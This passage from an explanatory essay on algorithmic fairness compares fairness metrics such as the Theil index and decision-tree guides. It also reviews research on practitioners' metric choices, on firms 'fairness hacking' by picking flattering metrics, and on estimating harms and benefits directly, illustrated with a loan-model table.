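Suppose the hospital has 80 hours of nursing support for 40 patients with identical needs, 20 in each group. Under one policy, every patient gets two hours. Under another, half the patients in each group get three hours and the rest get one. Both groups average two hours per patient under either policy, so comparing the groups shows no disparity. But the Theil index is 0 for the first policy and 0.131 for the second.

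If patients' needs differ, the hospital should measure benefit as the share of each patient's need that it meets. Otherwise, extra hours for the sickest patients would count as inequality. The hospital also has to compare policies with similar budgets, because halving everyone's hours would leave the Theil index unchanged.

For yes-or-no decisions with the usual benefits of 0, 1 and 2, the Theil index ranks two models exactly as accuracy does if they approve the same number of people from the same pool, because any extra false positive in one model comes with an extra false negative. When approval rates differ, the index can mislead by giving a better score to a more lenient model, as it does with Model 4. The index is therefore most useful when benefits come in degrees, and it adds little for an ordinary loan decision.

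### What decision trees leave out

Some researchers have turned questions like these into decision trees. The Aequitas fairness tree directs users to different error rates for punitive and assistive interventions. For assistive interventions, the paper recommends checking the share of people in need whom the model misses and the share of people it turns away who were in need.

Lending is arguably assistive, but a user who follows the advice still has to choose between the two rates, because they give opposite results for Model 1. The model refuses 25% of the unprivileged applicants who would repay and 17% of the privileged ones, so unprivileged applicants do worse on this rate. Among the applicants it refuses, 17% of the unprivileged and 25% of the privileged would have repaid, so privileged applicants do worse on the other rate.

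Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, offer a more detailed tree, the "Fairness Compass", which leads to a single definition of fairness. They argue that it makes the choice straightforward and lets an organisation document its reasons. This record is valuable because outsiders can see which answer they disagree with. But *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) objects that to answer some of the tree's questions, such as which features of the model matter most for fairness, users must already have the view of fairness that they are using the tree to find.

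A tree for choosing a metric also leaves the choice of model open, because many different models can reach the same value of that metric. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) used several mitigation methods to train models to similar levels of accuracy and fairness on five datasets. Of all the people whose prediction at least one method changed, fewer than 9% had it changed by every method. One model can close a gap between men and women by rejecting more men, while another can close it by accepting more women.

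Studies of practitioners suggest that many never choose a fairness metric carefully. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners use AIF360 and Fairlearn for the first time, on the task of predicting which school students needed tutoring. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. Most copied code from the toolkits' examples. In a separate survey, only 5 of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, and 14 of 24 said they would look for the fastest fix.

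*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports that 3 of 26 interviewees used explicit fairness metrics, while 11 used ordinary performance metrics instead. The sample is small, but it suggests that whichever metric a toolkit uses in its example code will strongly influence practice.

### Choosing a metric after seeing the results

A firm that calculates many metrics can publish only the flattering ones. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They trained a model on American medical expenditure data and compared black and white patients on 12 metrics. Eight showed bias against black patients and four showed bias against white patients. In a simulation, they made the model far more accurate for one group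 than the other, and the average odds difference and statistical parity difference still showed no bias.

Someone who wants a particular result can also try to get it by searching through groups. Patients in the medical data were divided in 134 ways, and at the usual 5% level about seven of these would show a significant gap by chance. The −12.1 point gap in true positive rates by race was just significant when tested alone, but not after a correction for 134 tests. The correction protects against false alarms, but a firm could use it to make a real gap look insignificant by adding irrelevant comparisons.

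Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, show that a firm can change a model's fairness score without switching metrics. They predicted who had public health coverage and always measured fairness by the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. They varied only the evaluation: whether to merge minority groups, whether to leave out small groups, and which of seven populations to test on, such as everyone or only residents of Los Angeles. The same model got vastly different scores across the 28 possible combinations. They recommend running every reasonable combination and publishing the whole range of scores, which they call a multiverse analysis.

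The most direct remedy is to fix the metric in advance. The audit protocol in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) requires auditors to make and document every design choice before they look at the data. A model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerated range, so an inconclusive result from a small sample doesn't count as a pass. Fixing the metric early doesn't stop a firm that already knows how its model performs from choosing a favourable one. The firm's audit plan is more credible if the firm gives reasons for it and files it with an outside body before testing.

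Publishing each group's rates limits the damage if the plan fails, because others can calculate what the firm left out. This works only if firms publish. Galdón-Clavell cites research on New York's hiring law which found that only 5% of covered employers had posted an audit, and that 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios. The tools may really be that fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them.

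Involving the people affected makes it harder for an organisation to choose a metric only for its own convenience, but those people may disagree. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), some participants rejected the equal opportunity difference because it ignores unqualified people, while others thought fairness among unqualified people was pointless. Participation can show an organisation which disagreements it still has to resolve.

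### One metric, several or none?

Meding and Hagendorff doubt that researchers should report every metric, because different metrics express different ideas of fairness and will often contradict each other. They would report only those with a justification. The best argument for a single main metric is accountability. A bank that reports many metrics can nearly always point to one that it passes, so committing to one, such as the average odds difference, makes it possible for the bank to fail.

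They also make the case for reporting several metrics. Doing so can reveal moral assumptions that are hard to see in a single number, and people affected by a model may care about a metric that its developers rejected. This argument is strongest where the choice of metric depends on an untestable belief, such as whether two groups would look equal if the data were unbiased. Someone who rejects the bank's belief needs other metrics to judge its model.

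One argument is about choosing a model, and the other is about reporting results. The bank needs one main metric to choose between Models 2 and 3, but it can state that metric and its reasons beforehand and still publish the other results, including the counts.

Another option is to combine metrics. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) gives each metric a weight and trains a model on the weighted combination. Its case studies match stakeholders in criminal justice and health care to the metrics they might favour, but these matches are hypothetical and drawn from the literature rather than from stakeholders themselves. People who disagree about which metric to use would also still have to agree on the weights.

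A more radical view is that metrics are poor substitutes for consequences, and that organisations should estimate harms and benefits directly. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) suggests utility-based measures for problems such as allocating donor organs. One of these, max-min fairness, favours the option that leaves the worst-off as well off as possible.

The table shows each group's total gain if a borrower gains one unit by repaying a loan and loses either half a unit or two units by defaulting.

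| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default costs 0.5: privileged | 45 | 42.5 | 44 | 48 |
| Default costs 0.5: unprivileged | 25 | 26 | 26 | 24.5 |
| Default costs 2: privileged | 30 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Default costs 2: unprivileged | 10 | 2 | 8 | −13 |

Unprivileged applicants do best under Models 2 and 3 if defaults do little harm, but under Model 1 if defaults are ruinous. In the second case, Model 2 removes most of their gain even though it has perfect statistical parity. Baumann also found cases where constraints meant to increase fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off. The bank could not detect this harm from any of the four metrics, which is a strong reason to estimate consequences wherever the data allow.

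An estimate of a loan's harms and benefits depends on how much a default harms the borrower, which the bank may not know or may have an interest in underestimating. Totals can also leave out things that people consider wrong in themselves. A court could find that wrongly detaining a few more members of one group prevents enough crime to benefit that group overall, but the detained people would still have a complaint. For decisions like that, an estimate of harms and benefits can inform the choice of metric, but the court still needs to know who is harmed by its mistakes.
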